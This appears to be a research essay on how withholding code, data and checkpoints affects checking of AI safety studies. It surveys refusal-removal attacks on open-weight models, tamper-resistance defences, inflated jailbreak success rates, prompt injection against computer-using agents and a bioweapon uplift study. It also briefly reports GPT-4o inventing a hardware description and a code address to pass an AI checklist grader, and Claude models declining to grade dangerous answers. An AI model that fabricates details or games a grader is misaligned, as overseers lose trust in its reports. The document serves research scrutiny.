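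### A defence with public scores and private answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing an open-weight model's refusals. The proposed safeguard trains the model so that, once this happens, many of its answers to dangerous requests contain serious mistakes. The attacker gets fluent instructions, and nothing in them shows which ones are wrong.

Russinovich tested eight models from five families, and seven met criteria set in advance. After an attack on these seven, an AI judge found a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written, in 51 to 90% of answers to dangerous requests. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than those for undefended copies under attack.

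The paper's artifact policy allows some checks and rules out others:

| Check | What outsiders can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Redo the rates and error margins from the numeric verdicts | Nothing |
| Rerun | Run the training and testing programs on their own inputs | The false answers used in training, the models' outputs, every checkpoint and some attack specifications |
| Rebuild | Train a defended model with false answers of their own | A way to confirm that their version matches the original |
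| Test on new data | Attack their own version | The defended checkpoints |

Russinovich acknowledges that "public code alone does not reproduce those artifacts", and offers the full scoring rubric and worked examples only to vetted researchers. The August 2026 version of the paper gives no address for the public release. Wallace and colleagues also kept their retrained models private in OpenAI's worst-case study.

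This caution is reasonable because the tests covered chemical and biological hazards, and even a false answer can contain real steps. A wrong instruction can also make a procedure more dangerous. In one audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially did so, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models.

However, all the published verdicts depend on the judge. To test it, an expert in these hazards labelled 140 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and reached a clear conclusion on 101 of them. The expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had reported, but found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers the judge had passed.

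This matters because the judge passed most of the undefended models' answers. If it reports fatal flaws in a share j of answers, the expert's figures suggest a corrected share of

0.86j + 0.40(1 − j)

For Qwen3-14B, the judge found fatal flaws in 90% of answers with the defence and 19% without it, a gap of 71 points. The correction changes these to about 81% and 49%, a gap of 32 points. Russinovich reports that a correction of this kind roughly halves the benefit of the defence but leaves it positive in every audited model that met the criteria. The correction is rough because it relies on a single expert and assumes that the judge errs in the same way on both sets of answers.

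Nobody could have discovered this from the numeric verdicts, because recomputing them always gives 90% and 19%. The expert had to read the answers, which outsiders don't have. Under the claim tiers that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, an independent panel could read them.

Even researchers who have the answers may be unable to grade them. Russinovich twice tried to use Claude models as a second judge, but they graded only 64% and 42% of the sample, short of the required 80%. They refused to grade the rest, which tended to be the most dangerous answers.

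Outsiders who want to try a new attack must first train their own defended model, which took Russinovich about 30 hours for a model with 31 billion parameters. If their attack succeeds, Russinovich can reply that they trained the model badly.

### What outsiders found in earlier safeguards

Several earlier defences looked strong until other researchers tested them. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a training method meant to preserve a model's safeguards through hundreds of steps of harmful retraining. They described it as the first method to withstand the attacks they considered.

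Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and one other defence. They found that a new random seed or different training software could overturn the original conclusions, and warned developers and policymakers not to rely too heavily on such methods.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR again, along with SEAM, a newer defence that makes a model deteriorate if someone retrains it for harm. It used two simple attacks that involve no retraining. The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after the more effective attack.

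| Set of test prompts | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against this attack on two of the three sets, while TAR resisted it better. But Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. The attack's success rate against SEAM on AdvBench was only 4% with one version chosen at random, but 84% with one version chosen in advance using separate prompts, so an attacker would not need many attempts.

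The paper also gives conflicting results for TAR, 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same full search on HarmBench. Readers can't resolve the conflict without the score for each prompt.

Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, whereas *TamperBench* tested the checkpoint that TAR's developers released. For most of its 21 models, it tried 40 settings of each of nine attacks, and discarded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under the attack that made it most harmful.

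TAR lowered that worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much worse at the knowledge test. Before any attack, the TAR checkpoint scored about 0.18 on that test, compared with 0.45 for the same model without the defence. About 0.08 of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Kuo and colleagues found a similar loss in their own TAR model, which scored 47% on a related test, compared with 68% for the undefended model. Outsiders might therefore have noticed the problem without the original checkpoint. But the checkpoint shows that the original model has the same problem, so the loss did not come from a faulty rebuild.

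Published code also helps others improve a defence. *TamperBench* searched for better settings for one defence, Booster. On one model, the new settings cut harmfulness after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, although the defence still failed against the full attack. The researchers retuned both attacks against the new version, so the improvement was not limited to the attack used to choose the settings.

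### Why two attack success rates may not be comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two attack success rates can measure different things even when both are accurate. The paper studies attacks that use prompts, not retraining. In one published comparison, a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. But the comparison used the most promising of 392 answers per prompt for the new attack, and only one answer per prompt for the older attack.

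The number of attempts makes a large difference. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p at 1% and k at 392, this comes to 98%. An attack that almost never works can therefore look almost unstoppable.

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a comparison of 17 attacks, the best of which had scored 88% on a smaller Llama 2 model. They asked that model each of the comparison's original questions 50 times, without any attack, and got at least one apparently harmful answer to 83% of them. They did not have the same judge, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the result suggests much of the attacks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

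The study's 160 supposedly harmful questions were public, so Chouldechova and colleagues could read them. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten questions about political activity were meant to break OpenAI's rules, but the team considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as evidence that the models were unsafe.

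Errors by the judge can distort comparisons too. If t is the true share of harmful answers, c the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer harmfully half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46% and the second model wrongly appears safer.

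Suppose the university team's judge caught 95% of the retrained model's harmful answers but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they sounded cooperative. The measured 62% would then mean a true rate of about 49%. The safeguard would still have failed, but a claim that this attack beats another by ten points might be wrong. Readers can't detect this error from the team's published scores, but they might if they had a few dozen of the withheld answers.

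The judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless answers as harmful, at random, 96 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 38% of prompts. Real mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts, so the effect is probably smaller, but a study that counts the best of many attempts still needs an especially accurate judge.

Publishing code does not solve these problems if the code omits the calculation of attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it often does, and that papers often define these rates ambiguously. They had to run new experiments because the saved results from earlier ones lacked the necessary detail. A team that withholds its attack can still publish the number of attempts per prompt, the rule for counting a success and the verdict on each attempt, which would be of little help to someone intent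 on misuse.

### Rebuilding attacks from their descriptions

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six papers on attacks against AI agents that operate computers or web browsers. The attackers plant text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, to make the agent disobey its user. The six papers reported success rates of up to 98%, mostly against hosted models.

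Saban recorded whether each target model was still available and whether the authors had released the exact attack texts. No team had released all of its texts, although one had released the model that writes them. Saban concludes that the headline numbers in four of the six papers can never be fully reproduced, because each paper combines a retired model with unreleased texts. The table in the audit supports a lower count, since it marks two papers as not reproducible, three as partly reproducible and one as reproducible only with the released attack-writing model.

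Saban then wrote new attack texts based on the descriptions in four of the papers and tried them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 attempts succeeded. The newer models may resist these attacks better, the attacks may depend on their original wording, or the originally reported success rates may have been too high. Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a target in two of the papers, but Anthropic had retired it.

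Saban thinks the wording explains most of the gap, because some of the original authors had used automated training to find unusually effective texts. The evidence for this is thin. A small automated search, limited to five attempts per case and costing about $10 in total, also failed in all 100 attempts, though a longer search might have succeeded. Both models were still vulnerable as coding assistants, where Saban's best handwritten attacks succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

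When a model's weights are open, someone checking a result can at least attack the same model, which removes the most obvious reason for a different result. If their rebuilt attack still fails, the authors could help determine why by letting one trusted person run the original attack.

### The pandemic study and its missing control group

One study of an open-weight model made a far-reaching policy proposal but kept its evidence private. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had 17 people spend one to three hours asking two versions of Llama-2-70B how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Some had no background in biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology. The organisers told them to say openly that they wanted to use the virus as a weapon.

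Meta's version almost always refused, while the version without refusals almost always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information, but the authors judged that one came very close.

Gopal and colleagues published selected exchanges but withheld the detailed chat logs and redacted the key information from their chart of results. They also wrote the scoring checklist in private. Readers therefore can't check how close that participant came, or how many of the model's answers were correct. Researchers with a legitimate interest could ask for more logs, which Gopal and colleagues would grant or refuse case by case.

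The paper concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how good the models' safeguards were. It proposed making developers liable for catastrophic damage if they released a model's weights or failed to secure them, and requiring them to insure against that liability. This proposal made the experiment part of the debate over whether companies should publish weights.

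Critics objected that the study had no control group of people who used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, claiming only that a model makes the information quicker and easier to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. But showing that a model is quicker than a search engine requires a control group that uses one. One author later accepted that the study did not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism, but stood by the warning about future models.

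1a3orn raised a similar objection in *Propaganda or Science*, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for studies with "clear control variables" and realistic conditions.

The non-profit Active Site has since run a randomised trial with such a group. According to *Bio hazards*, 153 people with little experience of biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet. The trial tested practical work instead of planning, and so few people succeeded that it could have missed a modest benefit. It therefore doesn't refute the 2023 study, but it shows that researchers can include a control group in such experiments.

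Anyone could tell from the paper's description of the experiment that it had no control group, even without the withheld chat logs. Releasing the logs would not have supplied one.

### Which mistakes withholding would hide

These cases differ in what someone needed to find the problem:

| Problem | What exposed it | Could outsiders have found it without that item? |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio | Public test questions | Hardly |
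| Harmless questions in a set of "harmful" ones | Public test questions | Only from any examples printed in the paper |
| TAR's loss of general ability | Released checkpoint | Probably, by rebuilding the defence, but with less certainty |
| A comparison of 392 attempts with one | The paper's text | No need; the text is public |
| Two different rates for TAR on HarmBench | The paper's text | No need, but scores are necessary to tell which is right |
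| No control group in the pandemic study | The paper's text | No need; the text is public |
| A judge that exaggerated the benefit of a defence | An expert who read private answers | No; they know only because the author reported it |

Readers can often find flaws in a study's design from the paper alone, but they usually need to see the test questions or the answers to find flaws in its measurements. The checker didn't need the code for an attack in any of these seven cases. Qi and colleagues provide the best evidence that code matters too, because the training software affected their results.

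This suggests that a safety team can often withhold its attack code with fairly little harm to science if it shares its test questions and lets someone outside the team read a sample of the answers. But these examples include only mistakes that people found. They would leave out bugs in withheld code, so they can't show how common those bugs are.

### What would settle how much is lost

A trusted institute could plant mistakes in safety studies to measure how much harder they are to find when files are withheld. It might take 60 completed studies whose authors agreed to hand over every file, and add one mistake to each, such as overlap between the training and test data or a bug in the scoring script. Some checkers would get only the paper. Others would also get the scores, the scores and answers, or everything. If checkers with only the paper and the scores found nearly as many mistakes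 as those with every file, withholding the other files would do little to stop others from finding mistakes. AI agents could do much of the searching, which would let the institute test each combination many times.

Planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, so the institute should also examine real studies. It could choose 100 at random from those that withheld artifacts, inspect the files privately and count the studies in which a main conclusion changed. If there were 10, the true share among all studies that withheld artifacts would probably be between about 4% and 16%. A similar audit of 100 fully open studies would show whether studies that withhold artifacts contain more mistakes.

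Some authors would refuse to take part, and those with the weakest results might be the most likely to refuse. The institute would therefore have to publish the number of refusals alongside the number of mistakes. If 40 of the 100 authors refused and 6 of the other 60 studies had a wrong conclusion, the share of wrong conclusions in the full sample could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

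## Do reviewers test the reasons authors give?

When a team withholds code, readers depend more on its reason for doing so. Reviewers who challenge weak reasons make authors think carefully about what they withhold. Without that challenge, a team that doesn't want to tidy up its code can cite safety as its reason for not releasing it.

### Five completed checklists

The completed NeurIPS checklists in five recent papers show how differently authors answer the questions about release. The papers aren't a representative sample, and a completed checklist doesn't mean NeurIPS accepted the paper.

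*DACE* trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other to make the defender harder to trick (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* measures how heavily someone can disguise COVID-19 misinformation before language models stop recognising it (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* trains models so that developers can better forecast their rarest failures (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* restores safe behaviour that further training had suppressed (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026). *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tests which kinds of safety training survive an attempt to remove a model's refusals (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025).

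| Study | Question 5: open data and code? | Question 11: safeguards for risky releases? | What the authors list as not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The attacking model; the unedited attacks, except under an agreement |
| Fillies and colleagues | No | Yes | The full data and code, except for approved researchers |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Yes | N/A | Trained models, attack texts and some prompts |
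| Li and colleagues | Yes | N/A | All models and datasets |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Yes | No | Nothing |

Four of the five teams withheld something, but only one answered "no" to the question about data and code. Yu and Fillies both share sensitive material with people who meet certain conditions, yet they gave opposite answers. Counting the "no" answers therefore misses much of what authors withhold.

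Yu and colleagues give the most detailed account. They list what they release, including the code for training the defender and an edited collection of attacks. They withhold the attacker's weights "for safety", and offer the unedited attacks to people who agree not to misuse them. A reviewer can compare this list with the paper's claims. Yu and colleagues claim that the attacker finds a wider variety of attacks than earlier methods do, but the list doesn't include code for training the attacker, so outsiders might have to rebuild it from the description in the appendix to check this. The "yes" therefore fits the claims about the defender better than the claims about the attacker.

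Fillies and colleagues cite "ethical reasons" and offer access to qualified researchers with a documented plan to improve safety or reduce harm. Under question 4, they instead offer access to verified researchers with ongoing projects, so an applicant can't be sure who qualifies. Their dataset consists of 700 disguised versions of 20 sentences, based on a published list of disguises. The paper prints one sentence at all five levels of disguise and reports which disguises work best. A reviewer could reasonably ask what someone who wanted to misuse the dataset would gain from the rest of it. NeurIPS allows rejection for missing code when the code is central to a paper, so the reviewer could also point out that the paper presents the dataset as one of its main contributions.

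Two teams answered "N/A" on safeguards because they released no trained models. Schwarzer and Niekum add that they trained their models to leak a password or use offensive words less often, so the models pose little risk. They also list what they withheld and say others can regenerate it from the published settings. A reviewer could test that claim by running the code.

Li and colleagues write only that they release no models or datasets. This explains why they describe no safeguards, but not why they keep the models private. Their method makes models respond more safely to harmful requests, so a modified checkpoint would probably be safer than the public original. Misuse is therefore unlikely to be the reason for withholding it.

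Agnihotri and colleagues reject the question about safeguards altogether: "Work is open-source and we are not the police." Their code is public, so readers lose little, but they don't say whether it could help someone misuse a model. They explain the lack of error bars just as briefly: "Too expensive." A reviewer could have tested that reason with a simple calculation. Each model was tested on 50 harmful prompts, so by the usual formula a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Repeating every experiment might have been expensive, but they could have calculated this margin from the results they already had.

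The checklist has no space for a reviewer's verdict on any of these answers. To find out whether anyone objected, a reader has to search the reviews, which NeurIPS publishes on OpenReview for accepted papers. Rewriting two vague sentences about withheld files would take a few minutes, and authors can do much more than that after review. Schwarzer and Niekum report that the experiments they added at that stage used roughly 4,200 GPU hours.

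### The NeurIPS trial of an AI checklist assistant

In 2024 NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant that checked their answers to the paper checklist before submission (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). For each question, GPT-4 received the paper, the authors' answer and their justification. It then wrote comments and marked the answer as either free of significant problems or in need of improvement. Authors used the assistant voluntarily, and reviewers never saw its comments. Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, some of them repeat versions of the same paper.

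Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, which let the team see what had changed. The authors had rewritten at least one justification in 39 of these papers and changed at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The most common change of answer, in five papers, was from "N/A" to "yes" on whether the authors had documented new artifacts. In three papers, the answer on error bars changed from "no" to "yes".

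Some authors also planned to improve their papers, but more planned to improve the checklist. In a survey after the trial, 35 responses described specific changes. Fourteen authors intended to write better justifications, while six intended to add details about experiments, data or computing. Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused the changes, and authors who volunteer for such a trial and return for a second check are probably more careful than most.

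The assistant assessed the checklists poorly. For every author, it marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers as needing improvement, so its verdicts did little to distinguish careful checklists from careless ones. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. On the question about research ethics, its scores varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers.

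The assistant was also easy to fool. The team had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware in one case and a web address for the code in another, and the assistant accepted such inventions. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

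The assistant in the 2024 trial read only the text of each paper and could not follow links. Today's AI agents can open a repository and try to run the code, so they would catch an invented address. Testing a safety reason also requires facts from outside the paper, such as whether a similar tool is already public. An agent could search for one, but the trial doesn't show how well that would work.

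### Artifact sharing under stricter rules

Computer-security conferences have gone further than NeurIPS in demanding artifacts, so their records show what stricter rules can achieve. For the largest study, *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) built a program to find artifact links in nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over that time. Recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with further increases, but they did coincide with a clear move towards more stable hosting services.

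This seems to conflict with the jump in available artifacts at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, when USENIX made sharing compulsory, but some of that jump probably came from authors who would have shared their code anyway and now had to have it checked. *USENIX Security*, the online tally that recorded the jump, counts only artifacts that were evaluated. Before 2025, authors could post their code without applying for a badge. That code would not have been in the tally, though a program that searches papers for links would have found it.

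The tally also shows at which stage the artifacts dropped out.

| Year | Available | Functional, as a share of available | Reproduced, as a share of functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 92% | 66% |
| 2023 | 138 | 86% | 81% |
| 2024 | 142 | 89% | 79% |
| 2025 | 394 | 52% | 74% |

Once evaluators had found an artifact functional, they reproduced its results about as often in 2025 as in earlier years. Almost all of the change was in the share that earned the functional badge. The 190 artifacts without that badge include any that failed the test and any whose authors never applied, and the tally doesn't separate the two groups. For 2026, the tally so far lists 149 artifacts as available and 44 as reproduced, but these figures predate USENIX's 21 May deadline for artifacts from the year's second round of papers.

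None of these columns shows how often USENIX rejected an author's reason for withholding an artifact. To show that, USENIX would have to publish how many authors gave a reason and how many of those reasons it rejected. Even then, if 30 authors cited misuse and the committee accepted all 30 reasons, the reasons may all have been good, or the committee may have accepted whatever the authors wrote.

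A link to code in a paper is weak evidence that others can use the code. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined 1,372 papers from ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. Of these, 1,085 contained a link to an artifact, 941 had a link that still worked, and 796 led to something a reader could try to run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences. About 18% of the papers had working code, since only 40% came with artifacts and 44% of those ran. Introducing artifact evaluation made no statistically significant difference to either rate.

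Some links stop working soon after review. Authors often upload code to a temporary anonymous page to hide their identity from reviewers. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) looked for the artifacts of 104 papers that used language models to confirm software flaws. Two anonymous pages expired between the first check and the attempt to download them, and another repository was a copy of a different project's benchmark. Of the 104 papers, 59 had an artifact that the public could reach.

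Badges don't guarantee lasting access either. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts whose results evaluators had reproduced. About 12% were impossible to find or lacked key parts, and 27% of the complete ones required resources that might be hard to obtain.

Most of these artifacts probably went missing through neglect rather than fear of misuse. But if conference reviewers often miss a dead link, which takes seconds to check, they probably don't reliably test claims that releasing code would be dangerous.

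### Better habits or boilerplate?

Supporters of checklists expect them to work mainly before anyone reviews the paper. An author who has to explain why code is missing may decide to release it, or notice that the appendix omits a setting. The organisers who designed the NeurIPS checklist in 2021 hoped for this effect. If they were right, reviewers don't have to test every reason, because answering the question has already made authors more careful. Some authors added details to their papers after using the 2024 assistant, which offers some support for this view.

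Sceptics expect authors to learn which sentences get past reviewers and to reuse them. Klemmer, Schmüser and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*. They scored 200 papers, published at 12 conferences from 2018 to 2023, on up to 52 items that a transparent paper should report, such as its questionnaires and limitations. Only one of the conferences asked for transparency or reproducibility in its 2018 call for papers, but nine did by 2024. Yet newer papers were no more transparent than older ones, and artifact evaluation had no visible effect. Longer papers scored better, so some authors may have left things out for lack of space.

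Klemmer and colleagues also found that 11 of the 12 conferences do not require reviewers to read appendices or look at artifacts. That may explain why the new rules had so little effect. The study covers only one branch of security research, though, and ends before USENIX made sharing compulsory.

The evidence suggests that authors mostly change what someone else is likely to check. Security papers moved to stable hosting services around the time conferences changed their policies, and an evaluator can verify the hosting service by looking at the link. In the NeurIPS trial, authors lengthened the justifications that the assistant was grading. To check a safety reason, a reviewer needs time and knowledge of what is already public, so a checklist question alone probably does little to improve such reasons. Assigning a particular reviewer to judge the reason would give authors more cause to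 take it seriously.

The reasons authors give for withholding material can still be useful after publication, even if no reviewer tested them. Yu and colleagues name the items they withheld, so a reader in 2028 can check whether similar attacking models have become public and, if so, ask for the weights.

### What would settle the question

An auditor could read every checklist from one year of NeurIPS and pick out the papers that withheld something because of possible misuse. The audit should cover all the "no" answers about data and code. It should also cover "yes" and "N/A" answers that mention withheld material, or it would miss cases like the attacking model of Yu and colleagues.

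Experts who had not seen the reviews would then judge each reason by asking whether the authors named the dangerous item, whether they explained who could misuse it, and whether something equally useful for misuse was already public when the authors submitted the paper. Finally, the auditor would check the reviews to see whether any reviewer had questioned the reason.

Suppose 200 papers cited misuse as a reason for withholding code, and the experts considered 60 of those reasons weak. If reviewers had questioned 30 of the weak reasons and only 7 of the 140 sound ones, they would clearly be testing them. If they had questioned 3 of the weak reasons and 7 of the sound ones, or 5% of each group, a weak reason would be no more likely to be questioned than a sound one. Counting objections alone could not show whether reviewers test the reasons, because they may stay silent when a reason is sound.

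An audit of whether reviewers test authors' reasons for withholding code would need NeurIPS's cooperation, because the published reviews leave out most rejected papers and the private discussions between reviewers and area chairs. An audit of published papers alone would miss any paper rejected because its reason was bad, so it would make reviewers look more lenient than they are.

An audit also can't show what authors would have done without the checklist. Goldberg and colleagues recommend randomised experiments to measure the effect of AI assistants, and NeurIPS could run one too. Months before the deadline, it could tell a random half of the teams planning to submit that a named reviewer would judge their reasons for withholding anything. If those teams released more artifacts than the rest, or gave reasons that the experts rated as stronger, the prospect of a check would have changed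 what they did. If they only wrote longer justifications, that would support the sceptics' concern about boilerplate.
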